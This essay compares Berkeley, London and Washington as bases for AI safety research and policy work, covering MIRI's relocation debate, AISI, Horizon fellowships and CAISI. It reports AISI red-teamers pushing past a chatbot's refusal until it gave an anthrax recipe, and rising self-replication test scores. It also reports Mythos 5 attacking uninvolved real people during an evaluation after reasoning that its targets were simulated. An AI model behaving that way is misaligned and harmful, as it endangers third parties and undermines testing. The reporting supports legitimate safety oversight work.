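Around the same time, researchers at Anthropic shared unpublished work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Supporters of the Bay Area promise this kind of access. Redwood then put much of its effort into interpretability, partly because the field looked promising and partly because Shlegeris thought it suited his mathematical skills. In late 2022 the team devised a way to score how well published explanations accounted for a model's behaviour, and the explanations scored poorly. Shlegeris and Greenblatt now think they should probably not have worked on interpretability at all.

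Redwood's neighbours gave it staff, advice and an early look at a competitor's research, and it survived its mistakes to become one of the best-funded groups in the field. It is harder to show that Redwood needed to be in Berkeley all year. Anthropic could have sent its drafts to a group in Boston, and the bootcamp needed everyone in one place for only three weeks. Hiring is the strongest argument for being there permanently, since a new group with no track record could recruit people who already knew its founders.

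### The debate about leaving

In 2020, the community debated whether to stay in the Bay Area. Because of the pandemic, many rationalists no longer had to live near an office, and some began to look for a better place. MIRI was also considering moving to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. After six weeks of public discussion, mingyuan gathered the suggestions in a spreadsheet of almost 1,500 cells, but soon decided that a spreadsheet couldn't settle the question until people agreed on what they wanted.

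In mingyuan's view, what mattered most was a thriving community that met in person and a sense of physical, social and financial safety. For the community to follow MIRI to a new town, its members would need jobs, friends and partners, the right to live there, and an international airport within about two hours' drive. They would also need a way out if MIRI did not suit them, which a village with one employer could not offer. Mingyuan estimated, mostly by counting shared houses, that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. When mingyuan's household went through everyone they knew, they could name only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

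Mingyuan therefore recommended staying. If California became unbearable, the community should go to Boston, and if the whole United States did, to Oxford. Mingyuan had hoped for a different conclusion, because they disliked living in the Bay Area more than most of their friends did and would have moved everybody to Oxford if they could have done it by magic.

Others doubted that so much depended on Berkeley. Vaniver thought that if MIRI had always been in Oxford, San Francisco, New York, Boston and Seattle would still have had communities, and that these might have been healthier because they wouldn't have lost their keenest members to a single hub. He also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had left and seemed to be doing well. He mainly feared that the Bay Area would slowly get worse after the community had missed its best chance to leave together.

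In May 2021 MIRI announced that it would move "with high probability" and set out its criteria in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*. Above all it wanted a place where researchers could think clearly. It was looking for a quiet property of at least 20 acres, ideally more than 50, close to nature but within driving distance of a lively town. It also wanted affordable housing, a low risk of political violence, and neighbours whom staff would like and might recruit. After hundreds of hours of searching it had about 30 promising areas and two favourite sites. One was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson, a little over an hour by train from New York.

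Commenters objected to both sites. One, writing in a personal capacity, warned that small towns would make it much harder to hire good people, especially those whose partners also needed work. Another, who expected to move with MIRI and suffered from severe winter depression, estimated about a 40% chance of giving up on the Seattle area within a year or two. A third thought that a research institute in the woods would suit only one kind of plan and would put MIRI in a bad position if it later needed access to power.

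Seven weeks after the announcement, board member Blake Borgeson reported that MIRI would stay, mainly because it was uncertain about its strategy. It did not want to take on the large burden of moving based on a guess about what the organization would look like in two or five years. Bellingham also now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. MIRI planned to let more of its staff live elsewhere.

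MIRI's caution looks wise in hindsight, because it has since put much of its effort into advocacy, for which a forest campus would have been a poor base. MIRI stayed because it could not predict its own needs and because its two alternatives had serious faults, so its decision was not an endorsement of the Bay Area. Neither MIRI nor mingyuan listed closeness to AI companies as a criterion. Mingyuan wanted to be near a technology centre, but for jobs and recruits. In 2021 Anthropic was only just starting. The argument that safety researchers should live beside the labs has become much stronger since then, and the community has not held a comparable public debate that includes it.

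### What it costs to stay

Housing is the most obvious cost. In 2021 MIRI found that homes in Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as homes in Berkeley. Employers have to pay accordingly, so a donor could support more people for the same money almost anywhere else. Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)* advertises an entry-level post at $105,000 to $133,000 a year. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* offers fellows $8,400 a month for five months, plus about $15,000 a month for research costs.

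The AI companies push pay up further. Briefly's *The office block where AI doomers' gather to predict the apocalypse* describes safety researchers in Berkeley as a small group "outnumbered by the legions of highly paid technologists" at large companies. Shlegeris remembers a financial trader at the bootcamp who doubted he would ever work on AI safety because he would have to give up his salary. In hindsight, Shlegeris says, a safety job at an AI company would have paid him more. Non-profits near the labs are recruiting from people who could take those jobs instead.

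Those who stay answer that high pay also protects people. Adam Scholl, whom mingyuan quotes, pointed out that someone who leaves a safety organisation in the Bay Area can usually find another well-paid job, especially as a programmer, without losing their friends or their home. People can therefore try a risky new project, or quit one they no longer believe in. This argument works well for programmers, but less well for administrators or philosophers, and not at all for someone whose visa depends on a single employer.

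Newcomers also depend heavily on whom they know. Constellation offers continuing access to "select individuals and teams", and Mox chooses tenants for its private offices by fit rather than ability to pay. Being selective makes sense because a shared office's usefulness depends on the people in it, but critics see a closed social circle. The community can also be socially confining. One person who replied to mingyuan found Berkeley so left-wing that only other rationalists felt safe to talk to. Another commenter, Zack, argued that a community whose members keep quiet about unpopular beliefs will reason badly, even if none of them is harmed.

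Mox has tried to make it easier to get in by giving free access to the staff of 19 partner organisations, including MIRI, Redwood and GovAI, and by inviting safety workers visiting from Washington, London and other hubs to get in touch. People who cannot move to the Bay Area can therefore get some of its benefits by visiting, which also weakens the argument for moving there.

Washington is a continent away and three hours ahead, so Bay Area organisations have been hosting officials in California. Constellation runs briefings where senior decision-makers can learn about AI risks from researchers, and in 2024 it held a workshop in Berkeley on designing AI policy. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's best-known AI safety bills, has visited Mox. Such a briefing may well persuade an official that a risk is real, but congressional staff who are revising a bill and need an answer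 the same afternoon are more likely to call someone they already know in Washington.

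## The case for London: working beside a state testing institute

People who favour London think safety researchers should work near a government that tests frontier models itself. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument when they founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office that opened in September 2023. They wrote that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had offices. They also wrote that the British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and founded AISI, its testing institute, and that policy-makers and researchers were "all within 30 mins of one another". They added that many people in London wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

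The half-hour doesn't apply to Oxford or Cambridge. A company can also have an office in a city without doing safety research there. The founders were looking for tenants and donors, so they had reason to praise the location. But the part of their case about the government has become stronger since they wrote, because AISI has grown into the largest employer in McAleese's count of the field.

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate, because commercial pressure pushes labs to move fast even when their staff mean well. He thought technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the labs' safety teams, and all but one of the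 people he consulted told him AISI was the better choice. The job also relieved him of a worry about safety research inside a lab, which can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer.

Irving was recruiting when he wrote this, and he now leads Resolution. But he wanted only a few more researchers to work alongside policy-makers, and thought it would be bad if every researcher did.

### Inside AISI

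Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, then broke it up and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI now shares a part of that ministry with Burnham's own staff and a new AI Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who leads the taskforce, attends Cabinet (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). CAISI, inside the US Commerce Department, is several steps further from the president than AISI is from the Prime Minister.

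The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its testing team is the biggest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

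AISI studies how AI could be misused, for example to help with cyberattacks, and whether AI companies' safeguards prevent this. Other staff work on alignment, on how to supervise a system that may be misaligned, and on whether models can copy themselves or evade control. AISI also studies how AI could manipulate people and how society can cope as AI spreads through critical services. It can give more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The grants are meant to speed up work around the world, so a researcher may be able to get one without living in London.

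### From access to published results

An evaluation usually starts when a company lets AISI use a model before releasing it. AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, then tries to make the model do something dangerous. The New York Times describes four staff asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe and a list of equipment. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Findings also go to national security agencies and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

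This process has changed at least one major product before its release, and few safety researchers can point to a result that concrete. In 2025 AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons. All of them were gone before the model came out, according to *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA.

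Fixing the weaknesses that the AI Security Institute (AISI) finds doesn't make a model secure, however. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes vulnerabilities in every system AISI tested. Some attacks had become much harder. For certain kinds of malicious request, an expert needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. But models were also becoming more capable. Their success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These were controlled tests, so the results don't predict how often models would self-replicate outside the laboratory.

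AISI can work quickly when it has access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and six days after the announcement it published findings that security experts cited widely. Around the same time, AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. AISI keeps much of its other research private, so outsiders can't easily judge how typical these successes are.

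In July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking ability of a later model, Mythos 5, the model tried to attack uninvolved real people through software they relied on. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less pronounced problems. The researchers recommended that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

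The incident is embarrassing for a state tester, but the investigation supports the case for London. AISI compared models from several competing companies and published results that reflected badly on them and on its own test. A safety team inside one of those companies would have found that harder. Non-profits such as METR in Berkeley can also test several companies' models, but AISI has more money than most of these non-profits and has direct access to ministers.

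### The October 2026 funding

Shortly before the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money would almost triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by less than half if spread over four.

The government also promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the two companies would add up to £200 million between them, none of it in cash. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, plus access to a biodefence programme. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind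 will join some of the research. A credit presumably costs a company only what it takes to run the model, so the contributions will probably cost the two companies less than £200 million.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, run along the same lines as AISI. The government did not say when or where it would open or who would direct it, so it is not yet a reason to move to London. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reported concern that Nvidia's promise of computing power could make Britain more reliant on American technology. The biosecurity lab risks a similar dependence, because researchers who build their methods around donated models will need the donors' cooperation to continue.

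### The organisations around AISI

LISA's founders wanted to help people who had finished a training programme but had no job. Even strong graduates struggled to find one, because existing organisations were hiring few people. Those who continued alone had nobody to criticise their ideas, found it hard to meet co-founders, and lost time setting up a legal body that could receive grants. An ordinary shared office did not suit them, because they needed to discuss sensitive research in private and to find someone who could spare ten minutes to criticise their latest idea. Fox and colleagues wrote that no other office in London was reserved for AI safety professionals at the time.

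LISA offers desks at all hours, meals, meeting rooms and help with immigration. It mostly admits researchers with a record of good work or a convincing reference, and charges long-term residents according to their circumstances. Some former residents have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. The founders said that helping residents get safety jobs in industry was part of LISA's purpose, anticipating the objection that the best researchers would all go there.

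In a later strategy document, LISA names Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact among its residents. It also hosts training programmes, including MATS, ARENA and LASR, as well as researchers who work remotely for employers elsewhere. BlueDot's later move to San Francisco suggests that LISA can help an organisation grow but can't necessarily keep it in London.

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, such as hiding their real aims from the people who train them. It is the best example of what LISA's founders hoped for, because it rented space in LISA's office while working as a partner of AISI. A small company like Apollo gains from being near a government tester, which can use its results and give it credibility with the labs. The founders also cited Apollo in response to the claim that AISI made LISA redundant. They argued that AISI concentrated on the risks of frontier models,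 while LISA could house more fundamental research and some of AISI's partners.

GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, place GovAI in an "organic ecosystem" that emerged around AISI and the 2023 summit. GovAI is older than both, but its new London office fits their account better because its researchers can now meet officials without taking a train.

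Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say this ecosystem provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy. Those figures cover the whole industry of checking AI systems, most of which has little to do with severe risks. McAleese's count for London, by comparison, was 287.

Google DeepMind was in London long before AISI and would probably stay if AISI closed. AISI says the two recently signed a new research agreement. People can also move between AISI and a frontier lab without leaving London. No other city outside California offers that choice at the headquarters of a major lab. AISI still wanted some staff nearer the American companies and researchers, and set out its plans in *Announcing our San Francisco office*.

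### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Labour government elected in 2024 widened the institute's work to include AI-enabled hacking and other hostile uses of AI, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse and began working more closely with the national security agencies, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* by ADS Group, a trade association for defence and aerospace companies.

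AISI kept its research on alignment and control after it changed its name, although the new name suggests a shift in focus from accidents to deliberate attacks. Its investigation of Mythos 5, published twenty months after the change, was alignment research. But the government made its priorities clear when it announced the October 2026 money, speaking of "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". A researcher who studies how AI could help a hacker can probably get ministers' attention more easily than one who studies how a future system might deceive its makers.

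When the institute was renamed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to exploring how Claude, the company's AI assistant, could help British government agencies. This made the government a possible customer of a company whose models it tests. AISI has since published unflattering findings about Anthropic's models, which is some evidence that the relationship hasn't silenced it.

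### Pay and politics

AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, less than twice what Constellation offers for an entry-level post in Berkeley. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The New York Times. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 people expected it to be worth $900 billion soon.

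Low pay has not stopped AISI from recruiting. Xander Davies, an American who leads the red team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Keeping people may be harder, and some staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Several senior people changed jobs in 2026. Henry de Zoete replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving took charge of Resolution. Someone who joins AISI to work with a particular leader may find that leader gone within a year or two.

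AISI also depends on whoever runs the government. Rishi Sunak created it, Keir Starmer's government renamed it, and Burnham moved it to another ministry. It has proved more durable than many projects that a prime minister personally championed, and the October 2026 funding suggests that Burnham wants it to grow. But it now sits beside a taskforce whose job is to spread AI through public services and speed up economic growth, and ministers may one day have to choose between those goals and AISI's warnings. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has struggled to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

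### Access by permission

AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a company. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the arrangement "a system of patronage" that depends on American companies and, officials suspect, on the American government. AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times found that its researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safeguards with AISI but not their training methods. Someone who wants to study training would be better off inside a lab.

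The arrangement broke down in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The reason became clearer two weeks later, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and was entitled to ask "because they're American companies".

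Narayan lobbied against the policy, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the restoration of access. The interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since Kelly had already reported their exclusion on 9 September. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models in future, but would not promise that the deal would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

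Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should do more work that needs nobody's permission. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, and AISI could help make it the industry standard. It could also set requirements for British companies that test AI for hospitals or power stations, and study how to verify what AI systems and agents have done. Their proposal would give London a role even if American companies stopped cooperating, although researchers can use free software anywhere.

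AISI could also keep testing open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a study of hacking ability, AISI found that the best of these performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If AISI could test only open-weight models, it would be warning ministers about dangers that the best American models had posed for months.

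## The case for Washington: working where federal policy is made

The White House interrupted AISI's testing in September 2026 simply by asking two companies to hold back their models. That is a strong argument for working on AI policy in Washington. Most frontier labs are American, and Google DeepMind, the main exception, has an American owner. Congress can pass laws that bind all of them, and the Commerce Department controls exports of the chips they depend on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called labs' threats to move abroad "just theater".

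Supporters of working in Washington also think federal policy is hard to influence from a distance. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group there called the Center for AI Policy, described in 2025 what full-time advocates gain by living in the city. They give the same short pitch repeatedly, see from people's faces which version works, and pick up the local jargon and dress. An office near the Capitol also shows that their group is serious. People who fly in for a few days are jet-lagged and take whatever meetings they can get.

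Green-Lowe found congressional staff easier to talk to than outsiders expect. The most senior were hard to book, but once he got a meeting they were almost always happy to chat, partly because they hadn't already heard about AI's dangers many times. The topic is probably less new to them now, and a friendly meeting doesn't mean anyone will vote differently. But when a bill suddenly moves, an aide is more likely to call someone they have met twice.

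### How the Horizon Fellowship works

Few people who understand frontier AI know how to get a job in a congressional office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service finds people with this expertise and pays them to work in government. It took over the placements that Open Philanthropy began in 2021. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* explains how to apply for the 2027 group.

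Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Horizon assesses applicants through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. It looks for knowledge of a technology and doesn't ask for policy experience. Successful applicants train part-time online from January to March while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.

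Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a place. Most start work in the summer, almost a year after applying to the fellowship.

Horizon fellows can go to the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, usually for a year with the chance of a second. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks, for six months. Past hosts include the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Senate Commerce Committee. The host directs the fellow's work, but Horizon pays the salary. Base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. A fellow with several years' experience earns about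 as much as the top of Constellation's pay range for an entry-level job in Berkeley.

A year is a long wait in this field, but Horizon has a second programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as it can. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. This is impressive even though the programme selects people who want such jobs, because many fellowships in other fields don't lead to any particular kind of job.

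### The objection to donor-paid staff

Horizon's director answered the conflict-of-interest charge in Politico's 2023 investigation by saying the programme had no policy line. Its rules partly support that answer, since the host supervises the fellow, and a senator can ignore a fellow's advice. But a donor can influence Congress without giving anyone instructions, by deciding which kind of expert Congress gets for free. An office spending its own money on a technology adviser might have picked a privacy lawyer or a labour economist. People who object that AI safety draws attention away from present harms therefore have reason to worry, even if every fellow is scrupulous.

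Horizon's defenders can point out that the office might otherwise have no expert and would then depend more on company lobbyists. That seems right, and it justifies the programme better than any claim that its funding has no influence. More openness about that funding would also help, since the 2027 advert states the pay but does not name Horizon's donors.

### Shorter programmes

GovAI and IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, train people to do policy research rather than place them in government. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered a $21,000 stipend for three months in Washington. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then agree on a research proposal with a supervisor. The result may be a journal article or an op-ed. GovAI also considers part-time fellows who already work in a government office or a Washington think tank, so an aide assigned to work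 on AI can study it without quitting.

IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows on the research track produce a paper. Those on the applied track do jobs closer to daily policy work, and former fellows have run workshops and helped assess grant applications. The stipend for the three months is $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows.

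IAPS fellows may work from Washington, London or home, but all must spend the first two weeks in Washington. IAPS is remote-first and warns that its London office will have less going on, so it presumably thinks the contacts in Washington are worth the travel costs. The arrangement also implies that people can get some of the benefit from a two-week visit. Fellows who stay in Washington throughout say their relationships with other fellows in the office are among the most valuable parts of the programme.

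### The think tanks

CSET, RAND and IAPS all produce research for officials. RAND is far bigger and older than Georgetown's CSET and has worked for the American government since the 1940s. It covers subjects from schools to nuclear weapons, but IAPS works only on AI.

Much of IAPS's work concerns chips. Onni Aarne, its research lead on the subject, has worked on mechanisms built into the hardware, including ways to verify a chip's location. Officials could use these to find out whether a chip had been smuggled to a country that isn't allowed to buy it. Mauricio Baker, a RAND researcher who mentors IAPS fellows, studies how countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement on the use of AI computing power. Both subjects require technical knowledge, but the results are useful only if somebody in government adopts them.

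People move easily among these places. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, went to the White House and then became president of RAND. Former IAPS fellows now work at RAND, and GovAI's staff, alumni and affiliates include people with experience at CSET, RAND and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Someone who joins one therefore also joins a network of possible employers. The network is less varied than it looks, since CSET, RAND and Horizon have all taken money from Open Philanthropy.

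### The federal testing centre

A technical researcher who wants to work for the American government would naturally look first at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its prospects were good in spring 2026. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified settings (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder reported that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations and that companies were giving it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. These versions show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. CAISI also convened the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings agencies together to work on AI and national security, according to CDO Magazine.

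CAISI made some of its work public, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI evaluated the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that gave the most sensitive new task to agencies other than CAISI. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The agencies must consult CAISI's parent body,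 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it continue. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI's public findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and argued that published tests help outside researchers and American companies. The day before, the House science committee had approved a bill from another Republican, Jay Obernolte, to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

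Despite this support in Congress, the centre has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026)). His predecessor had lasted only days. In the autumn the administration renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, using the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". By November it still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope the attention will bring more money.

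A partner can still publish. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that each question, such as how to synthesise a particular substance, has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised the danger. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The government chose the subject, which suggests that a small centre can get research done by directing a company with more staff.

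The NSA's programme is harder to assess. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). They were still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

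London is currently the better choice for a researcher who wants to test models and publish the results. Washington suits someone who has or can get a security clearance and is content to have few readers. CAISI's weakness is also an argument for joining it, since one good evaluator makes a bigger difference to a centre with $10 million a year than to AISI.

### Research or advocacy

Members of the Washington community disagree about how they should spend their time. In 2025 Green-Lowe reviewed the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on American AI governance and counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out government employees, technical researchers, field-builders and the ten people at his own group, which was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about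 three to one.

Green-Lowe thinks this is backwards. AI companies have strong incentives to release models before testing them properly, and in his view the hard part is changing those incentives, which takes political effort more than new knowledge. Governance research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. He compares it to surveying land for a building project, where a surveyor is well worth hiring if there are a thousand builders, but if there are only two, a third person should help build.

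He argues that much of the research is also several steps from any decision. An abstract paper may help a policy specialist, who may help someone drafting a bill, who may help the person trying to get it passed. Some of the benefit disappears at each step. He suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they have spoken to that month and what those officials will now do differently.

Green-Lowe allowed for the possibility that researchers do advocacy too by supposing that 200 of them each spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals. That adds the equivalent of ten advocates and subtracts the equivalent of twenty researchers, which still leaves nearly three researchers for each advocate. This may underestimate the best-known researchers, because one meeting with a scientist whom an official trusts can be worth many with a lobbyist.

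A more serious reply is that nobody knows which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI, and by 2023 he had only tentatively backed some policies. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it worried about drawing officials into regulating AI too early. Green-Lowe answers that some measures are clearly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to consult an insurer, an auditor or a regulator before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. Even a law that became obsolete within a few years would give some protection until then, and he thinks a fast-moving technology will be no easier to regulate later.

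Others say the movement should first learn how to lobby, or wait until it has more senior politicians on its side. Green-Lowe agrees that research into political strategy could be useful, but he says it would have to study particular senators, their donors and their chiefs of staff, and he sees little research of that kind. He believes money and persistence would solve the shortage of experienced advocates.

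His central point is persuasive, but the exact ratio deserves little weight. He classified people quickly, shared his list only on request, and had an obvious interest in persuading donors to fund advocacy. The count is also out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation alone had 34 employees by spring 2026, and campaign groups such as ControlAI now seek out individual legislators. Still, if the field had fewer than 60 advocates in 2025, that was hardly enough for a Congress of 535 members.

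### What the city expects

Anyone doing this work has to get on with both parties, because a researcher who is openly contemptuous of one will lose access whenever that party wins. CAISI's most visible defenders in June 2026 were Republicans, while Alex Bores, who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws, is a Democrat. GovAI describes its Washington fellowship as bipartisan and asks for even-handed writing, and IAPS calls itself nonpartisan.

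Conventional experience also counts for more than it does in Berkeley. Nearly half of the 28 people listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had worked for a government, a legislature or the armed forces. One had led personnel policymaking for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians, another was a Marine Corps pilot, and a third had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. The list also includes undergraduates and software engineers, so a government career is not required.

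Officials have little time to read. Horizon teaches its fellows to write memos, and IAPS fellows draft briefings and proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short briefing that explains the June order to members of Congress. A researcher used to writing 80-page reports will have to learn to put the recommendation first and most of the evidence in an appendix.

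It is less clear how openly people should discuss extinction. Green-Lowe says that some groups worried about catastrophe try to look like ordinary think tanks, to seem respectable or to avoid attacks from politicians. He thinks officials have no special reason to call such a group in an AI emergency if the disguise works, and no reason to trust it if the disguise fails. His view fits the experience of Horizon, whose critics emphasized its ties to donors. But a lobbyist can be blunt more easily than a fellow in a senator's office, who has to help with whatever the senator cares about that week.

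An election or a change of attitude at the White House can undo years of work. People who applied to Horizon in August 2026, before the midterm elections, will look for hosts in a new Congress. Someone who spent two years building a relationship with one office may find that its member of Congress has lost the seat. Getting to know several offices in each party is a sensible precaution, but it takes longer than most fellowships last.

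### Election money

People in the AI industry are now spending heavily on those elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The PAC wants a national framework for AI, which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress twice declined to block state enforcement in 2025.

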